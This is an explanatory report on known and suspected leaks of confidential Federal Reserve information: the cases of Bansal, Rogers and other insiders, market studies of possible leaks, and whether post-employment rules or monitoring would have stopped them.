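Mihm also described an earlier leak that led to milder penalties. Gustav Kress, who managed the Philadelphia Fed's bond and custody department, passed information to the brokerage Blyth & Co. between 1964 and 1967. He died a month after the leak came to light. Blyth had to close its bond department for 15 business days, and one of its vice presidents served a five-day suspension.

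Theode Langevin worked for the Federal Reserve Board for six years before moving to the brokerage E. F. Hutton. In the early 1980s, after leaving the Board, he tapped into the Fed's computer to get the weekly money-supply figures before their Friday afternoon release, which often moved interest rates and bond prices (TIME's *Filching Figures*). He received a one-year suspended sentence. Apart from Bansal's, his is the clearest case of a former Fed employee working at a financial firm and going back to the Fed for more confidential information.

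### John Rogers and the alleged link to China

John Rogers, an economist, was a senior adviser in the Board's international finance division from 2010 to 2021. He had access to restricted information about monetary policy and the FOMC. Prosecutors said that in 2017, at a conference in China, he met Hummin Lee, who worked for Chinese intelligence. Over the next few years Rogers met Lee and Lee's associates in hotel rooms in China, supposedly to teach classes.

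According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted*, Rogers collected economic data, briefing books for Fed governors, and information about US tariffs and coming FOMC announcements. He sent material to his personal email or printed it before traveling. Prosecutors later said he also removed classification markings before emailing documents to himself, and forwarded sensitive information to a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai days before seeing Lee.

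They described his rewards as university posts, money and help with his new wife. In 2023, two years after leaving the Fed, he earned about $450,000 as a part-time professor at a Chinese university. Although he took this job after government service, it was very different from the usual revolving-door job.

China could have profited from such information because it held about $816 billion of US government debt in October 2024. If it had sold 1% of that amount in ten-year notes before yields rose by 0.05 percentage points, it would have avoided a loss of about $33 million. But prosecutors said what China could do with the information, and did not describe any trade in their announcements.

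The inspector general's investigators interviewed Rogers on February 4, 2020. They asked whether he had ever shared restricted Fed information outside the Board, and he answered, "Never." He stayed at the Fed until 2021, and the FBI arrested him in January 2025. Prosecutors have not explained in their announcements what first made investigators suspicious.

On February 3, 2026, a jury in Washington acquitted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, according to *Ex-Fed Adviser Acquitted Of Espionage Conspiracy Charge* (Berg, 2026). The jury convicted him of making false statements to investigators, which Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) called the less serious of the two charges.

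In July, Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced the former Fed adviser to 38 months in prison. According to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case* (2026), prosecutors had asked for 60 months, and his lawyers for no more than the nearly 18 months he had already spent in custody. That time will count toward his sentence.

It is easy to read too much into either verdict. When announcing the sentence, the US attorney said that Rogers had spent years "secretly funneling" information to Chinese spies, but a jury had heard the conspiracy case and not found it proved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison* did not mention the acquittal. The conviction does mean that Rogers lied about something important. If the lie was "Never", the jury must have believed that he had shared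 restricted information with someone outside the Board. But the indictment also accused him of lying about his relationships with the alleged Chinese operatives, and the verdict alone does not show which answer the jury thought was false.

### A former governor's educated guess

Wayne Angell served on the Board of Governors from 1986 until February 1994, then became chief economist at the investment bank Bear Stearns. That spring he told its clients that eight or nine of the twelve Reserve Banks had asked the Board to raise the discount rate. These requests were secret, and they were a clue to how the Reserve Bank presidents would vote on the FOMC. Angell is not among the eleven because nobody established that he leaked anything.

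The Fed's inspector general investigated and kept the report confidential. Henry Gonzalez, a congressman who had read it, said it did not directly accuse Angell of using inside information, and that it raised the possibility of a "phenomenally educated guess". Angell said he had relied on his knowledge of how the presidents thought. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed Conducted Secret Probe of Alleged Leaks* (1994), he also told the investigators to investigate themselves, because their questions had confirmed that he was right.

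Angell's explanation is plausible, since he had spent years with these people and "eight or nine" sounds a little like a guess. But Gonzalez said that Angell had refused to hand over a tape of a conference call with clients. The tape might have helped settle the matter. A former official can pass on a secret as a forecast, and an investigator who has only the forecast may never be able to tell whether it came from inside information.

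### Comparing the cases

The motives in this table are partly guesses, because several of these people never explained themselves in public.

| Apparent motive | Who and when | Channel | How it came to light | Move to industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job | Gross and Bansal (Goldman), 2014 | Email, paper, conversation | A Goldman partner questioned a document | Yes |
| New job, probably | Cho, 2015 | Printouts | Not stated | New employer not named |
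| Trading profit | Thompson, 2020–24 | His own trades | SEC analysis of trading data | No |
| Trading profit | Langevin, early 1980s | Access to the Fed's computer after leaving | Not stated | Yes |
| A brokerage's trading profit, and a loan | Rough, 1982–84 | Telephone | Trial of the brokerage's former president | No; already a banker |
| Unclear | Kress, 1964–67 | Contact with a brokerage | Not stated | No |
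| Foreign state, as alleged | Rogers, from 2017 or 2018 | Personal email, printouts, meetings | Inspector general's inquiry; trigger not stated | No; later a professor in China |
| Grievance, possibly | Rao, 2019 | Printouts | Not stated | None known |
| Carelessness | Lacker (Medley), 2012 | Telephone | Medley's report; he admitted his part in 2017 | No |
| Unclear | McCarthy, 2011 | Thumb drive | The Chicago Fed's security systems | None known |
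| Unclear | Tahmasebi, 2014 | Email and online storage | Not stated | None known |

Only Bansal and Langevin clearly moved to a financial firm. Cho, Rao, McCarthy and Tahmasebi might also have done so, which would bring the total to six of the eleven cases. The other five did not involve a move to industry.

Leaving the Fed seems to matter more than where the person goes next. Cho, McCarthy and Tahmasebi all took files in their last weeks, and Rao took files after deciding to leave. An employee who is about to lose access has a reason to copy files now, whether for a new employer, as a keepsake or out of spite.

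Outside firms could get confidential Fed information without hiring anyone. Goldman, Medley, Bevill Bresler and Blyth all received it from someone inside, but only Goldman got it through a new employee. Rough was a banker throughout his time as a director, so he did not have to leave the Fed to work in banking.

McCarthy is the only person the Fed's own security systems clearly caught, though they may also have caught some of those whose detection prosecutors did not explain. Other cases came to light through a Goldman partner, the SEC's trading data and the brokerage fraud trial, which were outside the Fed's control.

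### Who is missing from the table

The table includes only people who were caught or whose part in a leak came to light, so they may not be typical of everyone who leaks. Printing 31 documents in a day or buying thousands of options leaves a record, but a former examiner can tell a new colleague over lunch what the Fed thinks of a rival bank without leaving one.

Uneven detection could badly distort the comparison of motives and channels. Suppose that 100 people take documents and 100 pass on secrets in conversation, and that investigators catch 20% of the first group but only 2% of the second. A table of known cases would then show 20 people who took documents and two who talked, even though both kinds of leak were equally common. Former employees can easily pass on what they remember, so the two clear cases involving a move to industry may understate how often the revolving door leads to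 leaks.

The table also leaves out people who did nothing wrong, so its eleven cases, spread over half a century, are not enough to tell whether a job at a bank makes an employee more likely to take documents. To find out, one would need to know how many people left the Fed for banks in these years, how many left for other work, and how many in each group took something.

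## How much Fed information leaks without anyone being caught?

Nobody knows how much Fed information leaks undetected. Economists have looked for indirect signs, such as share prices that move before an announcement, traders who bet the right way a few minutes early, and bankers who meet Fed staff around policy meetings. Their results suggest that news about monetary policy reaches outsiders more often than known cases such as the Medley leak imply. But most of these patterns also have innocent explanations, and none of the studies gives a leak rate.

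### Measuring a drift in prices

The best-known sign of undetected leaks is an unusual rise in US share prices just before the FOMC announces its decision. *The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift* (Lucca and Moench, 2012) found that, since 1994, shares had risen by about half a percent on average in the 24 hours before announcements. Those few days accounted for more than 80% of the equity premium, the extra return investors earn on shares compared with safe government debt.

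Suppose a share index rises from 4,000 at 2 p.m. on the day before an announcement to 4,020 at 2 p.m. the next day, a gain of 0.5%. On an ordinary day it rises about 0.03%, so the drift is the remaining 0.47%. One case means little, because the index often moves by 1% or more in a day. But suppose the drift also averages 0.47% over 130 announcements, and daily moves have a standard deviation of 1.2%. The standard error of the average is then 1.2% divided by the square root of 130, or about 0.1%. The average drift is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

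That still does not make it a leak. People who knew the decision early would buy before good news and sell before bad news, whereas investors who simply wanted a reward for holding shares through a risky event would earn it either way. If good and bad news were equally common, the two explanations might look like this:

| Cause of the drift | Before good news | Before bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
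| Leaks | +1.0% | −1.0% | 0 |
| Reward for risk | +0.5% | +0.5% | +0.5% |

So neither a large average drift nor the absence of one shows whether information leaked. *Informal Central Bank Communication* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) quotes Lucca and Moench as calling leaks "unrealistic from an institutional viewpoint". They also found no similar drift in US bonds, which someone with early news about interest rates would have an obvious reason to trade.

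*Pre-Announcement Risk* (Laarits, 2020) presents a model that produces the drift without leaks. In the model, investors are unsure whether to read a Fed decision as a sign about the economy or about the Fed's own intentions. Recent news resolves this uncertainty shortly before the announcement, and shareholders earn a reward for bearing it until then.

Attempts to repeat the finding have given mixed results. An update on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found a drift of about 0.4%, but only before meetings followed by a press conference. Kurov, Wolfe and Gilbert (2020), in *The Disappearing Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, extended the data to December 2019 and found that the drift had essentially disappeared after 2015, with or without a press conference. But the investment blog QuantSeeker, in *Trading the Fed*, still found the drift in data to December 2024, especially in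 volatile markets.

Martello and Ribeiro offer a way to reconcile these results. According to the abstract in Quantpedia's *FOMC Equity Drift Occurs in Periods of High Uncertainty*, the drift occurs mostly when investors are nervous, so it would fade in calm years and return later. That pattern fits a reward for bearing risk better than leaks, although leaked information would also be worth more at such times.

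### Good weeks and bad weeks

Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen (2018), in *Stock Returns over the FOMC Cycle*, found a longer pattern, in which shares did better every other week between meetings. They numbered the weeks, with week 0 starting the day before an announcement, and compared returns from 1994 to 2016. Shares beat Treasury bills by an average of 0.57% in week 0, 0.33% in week 2 and 0.46% in week 4. In weeks 1 and 3, shares lagged bills by 0.18%. A dollar invested in shares only in even weeks would have grown to $15.22, against $7.68 for a dollar invested throughout.

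The researchers connected this rhythm to the Fed for several reasons. Before 1994 the Fed made most of its interest-rate changes between meetings, and those changes clustered in even weeks. Even-week returns were also higher on days after the Board of Governors had met. The Reserve Banks must send the Board a request about the discount rate at least every two weeks, so policymakers regularly have an occasion to argue. Official publications and speeches did not explain the pattern, so the researchers concluded that news was reaching markets through informal conversations.

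This is an argument by elimination, and it could fail if the researchers overlooked another cause. It also works only if the news was better than investors expected, on average, for 23 years. The researchers accept this and argue that the Fed kept supporting the economy more than markets had predicted. About half of the even-week gains were rebounds after sharp falls in share prices, and those rebounds might have happened for other reasons. Martello and Ribeiro found that the strength of this cycle, too, depends on how nervous investors are. However, the pattern persisted in the three years after the first draft, which makes it less likely that it was a coincidence.

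Their most direct evidence of leaks comes from FOMC transcripts rather than prices. Committee members discussed leaks in 47 of the 144 transcripts available for 1994 to 2011. In November 2010 Richard Fisher, then president of the Dallas Fed, complained about a former governor who had boasted of being practically a voting member of the Committee. "He makes money off of us when he talks and sells," Fisher said, comparing this to insider trading.

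By contrast, none of the eleven known cases of Fed insiders who took or passed on secrets involves FOMC information that leaked in those years. The forty-seven discussions can't be counted as forty-seven leaks, because one newspaper article could come up at several meetings and a good reporter can guess correctly without a leak. Still, policymakers evidently believed that leaks were a recurring problem, and nobody was publicly caught.

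### Trading while reporters were locked up

A better test for leaks is whether traders bet in the right direction. *Can information be locked up?* (Bernile, Hu and Tang, 2016) applied this test to the Fed's press lockups, in which reporters received the FOMC's statement early, under embargo, to prepare their stories. It covered 126 announcements from September 1997 to June 2013. In 25 of them, the interest rate was at least an eighth of a percentage point away from what futures prices had implied.

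For each announcement, the researchers subtracted sales from purchases of stock-index futures and divided the result by total trading. If traders make 545 purchases and 455 sales, for example, the imbalance is 9%. In the half hour before a surprise, the imbalance in the direction of the coming news was 8.4 to 9.4 percentage points larger than before other announcements. The usual imbalance in this market is under 1%. The researchers found no such effect in the preceding half hour, when reporters did not yet have the statement, or before official releases of jobs, inflation and GDP data.

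The timing makes this the strongest statistical evidence of a leak, and it points to the lockup. A reporter or news organization might have passed on the statement, or a Fed insider might have traded during the lockup so that suspicion would fall on the press too. Skilled forecasters could also have made the trades, but they would have had little reason to wait for the lockup to begin.

There are some weak spots:

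- The researchers found no official document giving the length of the Fed's lockups, so they assumed 30 minutes.
- The effect appeared before 19 pieces of good news but not before six pieces of bad news.
- When they measured surprises by an established method, only four remained. Three of those had large imbalances in the right direction, but the overall result was not statistically significant.
- Their main test counted only the interest-rate decision as news. Acosta, Ajello and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication*, found that press conferences move most asset prices more than the written statements do.

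Bernile and colleagues estimate the traders' total profit at between $4.5 million and $210.5 million. They got the low figure by counting only the imbalance as informed trading, and the high one by assuming that informed traders were on the right side of every transaction. An earlier version of the study gave a range of $14 million to $256 million, according to Bloomberg (2014). Such a wide range gives little indication of how much information leaked or how many people had it. Bloomberg also reported that the Fed had tightened its lockup rules from October 30, 2013.

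Researchers have found early trading around other official news too. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) examined 30 kinds of economic announcement, 20 of which moved markets. Prices began moving in the right direction about half an hour before nine of those 20, and this drift made up about 40% of the total price change. Some traders must have had information that the wider market lacked, but they could have got it by collecting better data of their own.

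Interest-rate surprises may be partly predictable. In *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn’t Speak*, Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026) found the same predictability in surprises around Fed announcements as in those around economic data releases, when the Fed reveals nothing about its own behavior. A trader who positions correctly before an FOMC surprise might therefore be reading public information unusually well.

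Prediction markets, where people bet on events, give researchers more evidence because the researchers can see which accounts placed the winning bets. *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes combining price movements with measures of how much trading came before the news and how few accounts made the largest winning trades. Trades bunched just before the news suggest a leak, while trades spread evenly over the market's life suggest people were following public events.

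But *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), a study of the prediction market Polymarket, shows how easily such a test can mislead. In ten of its most extreme cases, prices moved sharply away from an outcome that then happened. An AI classifier labeled all the extreme cases "directional drift", but it could not abstain, and the study had selected those cases for their drift.

### Taxis and calendars

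Another approach is to look for signs of conversations between Fed and bank employees. Finer (2018), in *What Insights Do Taxi Rides Offer into Federal Reserve Leakage?*, used New York's public records of yellow taxi rides from 2009 to 2014. He counted rides between the area around the New York Fed and the areas around major banks' headquarters. He also counted cases in which one passenger from near the Fed and another from near a bank got out at about the same place and time, which might mean they were meeting for lunch.

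Fed staff may not discuss monetary policy with the public during a blackout period before and during FOMC meetings. In the years Finer studied, the blackout ended at midnight on the day after the announcement. Rides from the banks to the New York Fed between 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. roughly doubled soon after it ended, but that was less than half an extra ride per meeting. Lunchtime destinations shared by riders from the banks and the New York Fed rose by slightly more than one per meeting, or at least 50%. In total, Finer estimated about 1.6 extra encounters around each announcement, or about 13 a year.

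He considered this a conservative figure because people also walk, take the subway and use the telephone. But taxi records do not identify passengers, so some of the encounters may have involved people who worked for neither the Fed nor a bank. The records also do not show what anyone discussed. Staff who had avoided bankers during the blackout may just have been catching up with them, though this does not fully explain the lunches, which began to increase around the day before the announcement. Some contact is also part of the job, because the New York Fed expects the banks it trades with to supply market commentary.

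The later, published version of the taxi research, *When Bankers Go to Hail*, leans toward an innocent explanation for the meetings. More contact between the Fed and banks tended to precede weaker stock returns, particularly around the Fed's public announcements. The study suggests that the Fed seeks out bankers when it has private bad news about the economy. If the bankers had learned that news and traded on it heavily, prices should have fallen around the time of the meetings and fallen less later. A small leak to a few people could still have gone unnoticed.

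*Information Transmission from the Federal Reserve to the Stock Market* (Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) uses 29,000 entries from Fed governors' calendars between 2007 and 2018. According to Vissing-Jorgensen's summary, share returns were 0.15 percentage points higher on even-week days when governors spoke with Reserve Bank presidents than on other even-week days. Returns were especially high when officials also commented publicly or governors gave media interviews. This suggests that news of policy discussions reaches markets quickly. However, public comments are not leaks, and officials may arrange more calls when something important is already happening.

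### When officials mean to talk

Some of what these studies detect may be deliberate. Vissing-Jorgensen writes that officials can talk anonymously to prepare markets for a decision without committing themselves to it, to explain their thinking, or to float an idea and see how people react. Officials who disagree can also try to move investors' expectations, because a committee that dislikes surprising markets will find it harder to choose a policy nobody expects. In *Central Banking with Many Voices* (2020), she calls the private side of this competition a "quiet cacophony".

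She thinks accidental disclosures are unlikely to explain such a regular pattern in share prices, and that systematic trading by Fed insiders is very unlikely. If she is right, much of the information gets out because officials find it useful to release it. Share prices cannot show whether the information came from a briefing the chair approved or a disclosure that broke the rules, so the leak rate depends partly on which conversations one counts as leaks.

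Either kind can give paying clients an advantage. In 1999 the manager of the Fed's market operations told the FOMC that a bond trader relying on public announcements and data would recently have lost a lot of money, while one who subscribed to "all the high-priced insider rags" and followed officials' remarks would have done much better.

Research on the euro area has the advantage of starting from leaks that certainly reached the public. Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder, in *Central Bank Communication by the Economics of Public Policy Leaks*, built a database of newswire reports that cited anonymous sources on monetary policy, and concluded that many of the leaks probably came from insiders with minority views. In a blog post for the ECB, the euro area's central bank, the researchers reported fewer leaks since 2020 and advised investors to ignore most of them because they were generally a poor guide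 to decisions. The database shows how often such reports appear, but it misses anything a source tells only a bank or a private newsletter.

### Why leaks about banks are harder to count

None of these studies measures how often confidential supervisory information leaks. The closest is Reeb, Zhang and Zhao (2014), cited by Bernile and colleagues, which found signs that policy news about regulated industries reaches some investors early. Researchers have a date to work from because that news eventually becomes public, whereas a bank's CAMELS rating normally never does.

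Some people trade on supervisory information, as Richmond Fed examiner Robert Thompson did. But a researcher who saw only unusual trading before a bank reported its results could not tell whether the source was an examiner, an auditor or someone at the bank. And much of the confidential information that reached Goldman Sachs gave nobody an obvious reason to buy or sell shares.

Even a researcher with access to the ratings would struggle to detect leaks from share prices. Suppose that a leaked downgrade lowers a bank's share price by 0.2% on average before the bank hears of it, and that the shares normally move about 2% a day. The researcher would need about 400 leaked downgrades for the average fall to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If only one downgrade in ten leaked, the average fall across all downgrades would be 0.02%, and the researcher would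 need about 40,000 of them. The few hundred US banks with actively traded shares would not receive nearly that many.

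## Would limits on changing jobs, or other controls, have stopped these leaks?

Limits on changing jobs would have stopped few of the known leaks. One such limit already applied to Rohit Bansal, but Goldman Sachs hired him anyway. Jason Gross and Jeffrey Lacker were still working for the Fed when they passed on or confirmed its secrets. Monitoring email, printers and portable drives could have caught more people, but only if someone had followed up on the alerts. In 2026 the Fed's inspector general reported that the Board of Governors had never properly investigated two employees who set off hundreds or thousands of alerts while preparing to leave.

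### The one-year rule

The main limit on examiners' next jobs is section 1820(k) of title 12 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2004. The bank regulators' rules for carrying it out are in the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). The law applies to anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year at the regulator. For a year after leaving, that person may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from the bank or a company that controls it.

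If a former examiner breaks the rule, the regulator must seek a ban from the industry of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) lets the Fed's chair waive the rule for an individual after certifying that the waiver would not affect the integrity of supervision.

The restriction covers only the bank that the examiner supervised. An examiner who led a bank's supervision for three years can leave and immediately join its closest competitor, or an investment bank that advises both.

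It also covers few people. For years it applied only to the main examiner at firms with more than $10 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Fed Extends Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2016). In November 2016, three months after its order against Goldman, the Federal Reserve (2016) extended the rule to deputies and other senior staff, raising the number covered from about 100 to about 250. The Fed also barred former Reserve Bank officers from representing banks or other outsiders before Fed employees for a year after leaving, and barred current Reserve Bank employees from discussing official business with those former officers during that year.

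The current policy is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners and Work Paper Reviews* (2021). To count as a senior examiner, a person must have a lasting assignment to one bank or group, lead its examination, deal with its staff routinely, and have a say in more than one of its ratings. The work must also take up more than 70% of the person's time for at least two months in a row. The policy leaves out:

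- members of a bank's examination team who have no leadership role
- people who lead the supervision of several unrelated banks at once
- specialists who spend less than two months a year on a bank, or who come in only for an unplanned event such as a fraud investigation
- everyone who examines small community banks.

These tests pick out people with power over a bank. That makes sense if the worry is that an examiner will raise a bank's rating in the hope of a job there, because only someone with a say in the rating can do that. But a leaker needs only access to confidential information, and a junior analyst may see most of the same papers as the team's leader. The analyst can go to work for the bank the week after leaving the Fed.

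In a 2020 evaluation, the Fed's Office of Inspector General found that four Reserve Banks took different approaches to deciding who counted as a senior examiner. The 2021 policy was partly an attempt to make their approaches consistent.

The policy also has a check that covers junior staff. When any examiner takes a job at a bank they examined in the past year, the Reserve Bank must have independent colleagues review the examiner's work on that bank, normally within 60 days. The reviewers look for signs that the examiner went easy on the bank, for example by dropping a criticism without a good reason. The policy includes no instruction to check what the examiner printed, copied or emailed before leaving. Adding one would take little extra work, since the Reserve Bank already has to open a file on the person.

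### Running the rule against the Goldman case

Bansal had examined Bank A, so the restriction barred him from working there. He had not led the examination of Goldman, so he was free to join it. The state and Goldman's lawyers disagreed about whether he could work on Bank A's affairs once he was at Goldman.

The Fed's regulation gives the state's side a little more support, because it treats someone as a bank's consultant only if the person "works directly on matters for, or on behalf of" the bank, as Bansal did. But the objection that Goldman was paying him remains. A better rule would bar former examiners from working on the bank's affairs for anyone. That would have kept Bansal away from Bank A's file, but would not have stopped him from using the Fed's draft examination framework to win business from other banks.

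If the law had instead kept every examiner out of the whole financial industry for a year after leaving, Bansal, who left the New York Fed in March 2014, could not have joined Goldman until March 2015. By then Bank A's September rating would have been out of date. The draft framework might still have been valuable, since the Fed could take years to publish such a document. Bansal's friend might also still have been at the New York Fed and willing to send it.

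Rules about leaving did not apply to Gross, because he had not left. The 2016 ban on discussing official business with former officers comes closest to addressing his situation and the dinner at which Bansal may have learned Bank A's rating. But it might not have covered Bansal, who was a lead examiner and perhaps not an officer. Gross was already breaking a rule against sharing CSI, so a second prohibition would have added little by itself.

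A ban on contact is at least easier to enforce than a ban on sharing secrets. A compliance officer would have to read an attachment to know whether it was confidential, but could see from the email address alone that an employee had written to a former colleague about 20 times in two months. The New York Fed may well have had Bansal's personal email address in its personnel records.

Email software at the New York Fed that blocked transfers to outside personal accounts would have stopped Gross or forced him to use another method. The monitoring that the Fed later required of Goldman could also have caught the documents. Some of the pages carried the Fed's own confidentiality labels, so a simple text search could have found them.

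### The inspection lists at KPMG

A case from auditing also involved one person who changed jobs and another who stayed behind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of US audit firms and keeps secret which audits it will inspect until shortly before its inspectors arrive. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in these inspections.

In 2015 Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG and brought confidential files with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector who had passed him information while she worked there, joined KPMG a few months later. Jeffrey Wada stayed at the PCAOB and supplied lists for 2016 and 2017, while hoping for a job at KPMG. The firm's partners used the 2016 list to review the chosen audits again before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in 2017, after a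 KPMG partner learned that her audit was on the new list and reported the leak.

In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leaked inspection plans and over its auditors' cheating on training tests. Prosecutors obtained guilty pleas, and a jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner of wire fraud. The convictions were later overturned because they depended on treating the PCAOB's inspection plans as property, a theory that the Second Circuit rejected in David Blaszczak's case in 2022.

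A one-year bar on joining KPMG would have made Sweet's list useless, since the 2015 inspections would have been over before he arrived. Wada would have had the same access, but less reason to use it if he had known that KPMG could not hire him for a year after he left. The best argument for job limits as a defense against leaks is probably that they can discourage people who have not yet left. They would not deter someone like Gross, if he was simply helping a friend.

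### What research says about the revolving door

Critics of the revolving door worry that regulators go easy on possible future employers and later use their inside knowledge to help the employers they join, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the 2008 financial crisis, called for a "lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated", according to PBS.

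The case for letting regulators change jobs freely is that agencies need capable people, who will not join if they can never leave. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi set out both positions and tested them using the career histories of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators who had posted their résumés on a professional networking site.

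*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared these careers with regulators' enforcement actions in different states. More regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks rewarded lenient regulators with jobs. More people also joined the regulatory agencies at those times, and arrivals increased more than departures did.

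The researchers concluded that their results did not fit a "quid pro quo", in which a regulator trades leniency for a job. They preferred an explanation they called "regulatory schooling", in which people learn the rules by working for a regulator, and banks pay more for that knowledge when enforcement is strict. But regulators who expect to sell their expertise may favor rules complicated enough to make it valuable.

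The study is good evidence against the idea that most moves happen because examiners trade favors for jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about individuals. A few examiners could soften their reports for a future employer without changing the totals for a state. People who post résumés online may also differ from those who don't. Lucca worked for the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer.

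The same data suggest a drawback to strict limits, which the researchers warned could make it even harder to attract and keep good staff. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of the people who started work as regulators in 1988 were still regulators three years later, compared with only 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Cochrane (2014), an economist who reviewed the study on his blog, read one of its charts as showing that about 10% of the sample moved between regulators and the industry each year, in either direction. The one-year rule affects only a small part of these moves.

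Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, followed executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015 and found that the number of former regulators among each firm's top executives rose by 24%. Former regulators earned more than comparable executives. In the quarter after a firm hired one, its risk fell and it did more to manage risk, especially if the new executive came from an agency that supervises banks' safety. Unregulated firms showed no such improvement.

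Investors liked these appointments too. Shive and Forster found that a firm's shares rose an average of 0.6% more than its industry's on the day it announced one, or 0.8% more if the appointee was a director or one of the top three executives. For a firm worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million, far more than one executive's pay. Investors may have expected better risk management, but the price would also rise if they expected the new executive to have useful friends at the regulator or to know its plans.

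Neither study includes data on leaks. Lucca and his colleagues used data on careers and enforcement actions, while Shive and Forster used data on appointments, share prices and measures of risk. Their results are compatible with a fair amount of leaking. If a former examiner secretly showed a bank the Fed's unpublished standards for risk management, the bank might improve its risk management in response, which would look like a success in Shive and Forster's data.

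The Goldman case fits the schooling explanation. Joseph Jiampietro wanted Bansal for his knowledge of regulation, and there is no evidence that Bansal had done Goldman a favor as an examiner, but Bansal still brought stolen documents. So even if most moves are about expertise, they may still lead to leaks.

### Rules on talking to outsiders

Nobody changed jobs in the Medley case, so the relevant rules are those on talking to outsiders. The blackout period around each FOMC meeting applies to Committee members as well as staff. At other times, the Committee's policy on external communications still restricts private conversations, particularly with people who could profit from them.

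In July 2026, the campaign group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW, 2026) asked the inspector general to investigate a speech by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. Bowman spoke at an invitation-only dinner hosted by Bank of America on June 17, hours after an FOMC meeting and still within the blackout. CREW argued in *Federal Reserve watchdog should investigate Vice Chair’s Bank of America dinner attendance* that the event could have given the bank a "prestige advantage" over its competitors even if she revealed nothing confidential. It also asked whether her remarks could have helped the bank or its clients to "profit financially". These are CREW's allegations and not findings.

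The blackout would not have prevented Lacker's call, because it was not in force at the time. He spoke to the Medley analyst Regina Schleiger on October 2, 2012, 19 days after the September decision and three weeks before the next meeting. The rules on confidential information did apply, but he knew them well, so more training would probably not have helped much.

The official on the telephone decides whether a conversation has gone too far, and nobody else hears it. A colleague listening to Lacker's call could have interrupted, or at least told the Fed afterward that Schleiger had a detail from the confidential papers. The colleague would also have been a witness for investigators. A list of Lacker's calls would have helped less, because investigators mainly lacked an honest account of what he had said.

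Officials would have fewer useful conversations if a colleague joined every call, and some of their contacts would stop being frank. The Fed could reduce this problem by requiring a second person only when an official talks to a firm that sells information to investors. That rule would have covered Lacker's call, but officials could easily ignore it in a chance meeting or on an evening call from a private telephone.

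### Watching the printers and the email

For the other known cases, a limit on jobs would seldom have been the best defense.

| Who | Would a limit on jobs have helped? | What might have worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Cho, McCarthy, Tahmasebi and Rao | Doubtful; none is known to have joined a bank he examined | Checking what they printed, copied and emailed in their last weeks |
| Thompson | No; he was still an examiner | Having his broker send his trading records to the Fed |
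| Rogers | Probably not; he earned most of the known money in academia, after leaving | Checking his personal email transfers and trips abroad |
| Rough | No; he was already a banker | Withholding the Reserve Banks' recommendations from directors, as the Fed later did |
| Langevin | Possibly; he had joined a brokerage | Closing the computer access he used after leaving |
| Kress | No; he was still at the Fed | Unclear |

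The Board already uses data loss prevention software, which scans files that employees email, upload, print or copy to a drive. If it detects sensitive information, it can block the transfer or alert security staff. An inspector general's memo, *Testing Results for the Data Loss Protection Solution Used by the Board* (Sheridan, 2020), identified ways to strengthen the software. The Federal Reserve OIG (2024) later told the Board to define how staff should review the software's alerts and pass serious ones to senior officials.

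In July 2026 the Federal Reserve's inspector general published a much broader criticism, *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program*. It found that four parts of the Board ran separate programs to protect information, with no one in charge of all four. None of the programs had its own budget. The program for FOMC secrets had the equivalent of about a third of one employee, and the one for CSI had a single employee. Both depended mainly on the information technology division to detect leaks.

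The Board had also never drawn up a list of the information it most needed to protect. It had no separate security classification for CSI, even though 56% of its workforce could have access to some of it. In 2016, the inspector general recommended an agency-wide strategy for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, but ten years later the Board had not finished it.

The evaluators were especially worried about foreign governments, which want the Fed's economic analysis and forecasts. They cited John Rogers's dealings with China, which had begun by 2017. Yet the Board required only employees with a security clearance, about 12% of the workforce, to report trips abroad. Another 2026 evaluation found that 39% of the workforce could see sensitive FOMC information, and most of those employees could travel anywhere without telling the Board.

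In 2022, after an employee announced plans to leave, the software produced more than 8,000 alerts about that person in a little over a month. The employee uploaded 45 gigabytes of data to an insecure online storage service. The technology staff warned the employee's division, but the uploads continued, and the employee emailed files to several people in China. Officials from four parts of the Board met about it but took no action, because the employee's own division had decided the activity was routine work.

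The division may have been right. Board economists write papers with colleagues abroad and send them large files, and more than 200 alerts a day suggests the software was reacting to something ordinary. But the division was judging one of its own people, and nobody independent checked its explanation, because the Board did not convene the senior group that handles serious incidents, which includes the inspector general.

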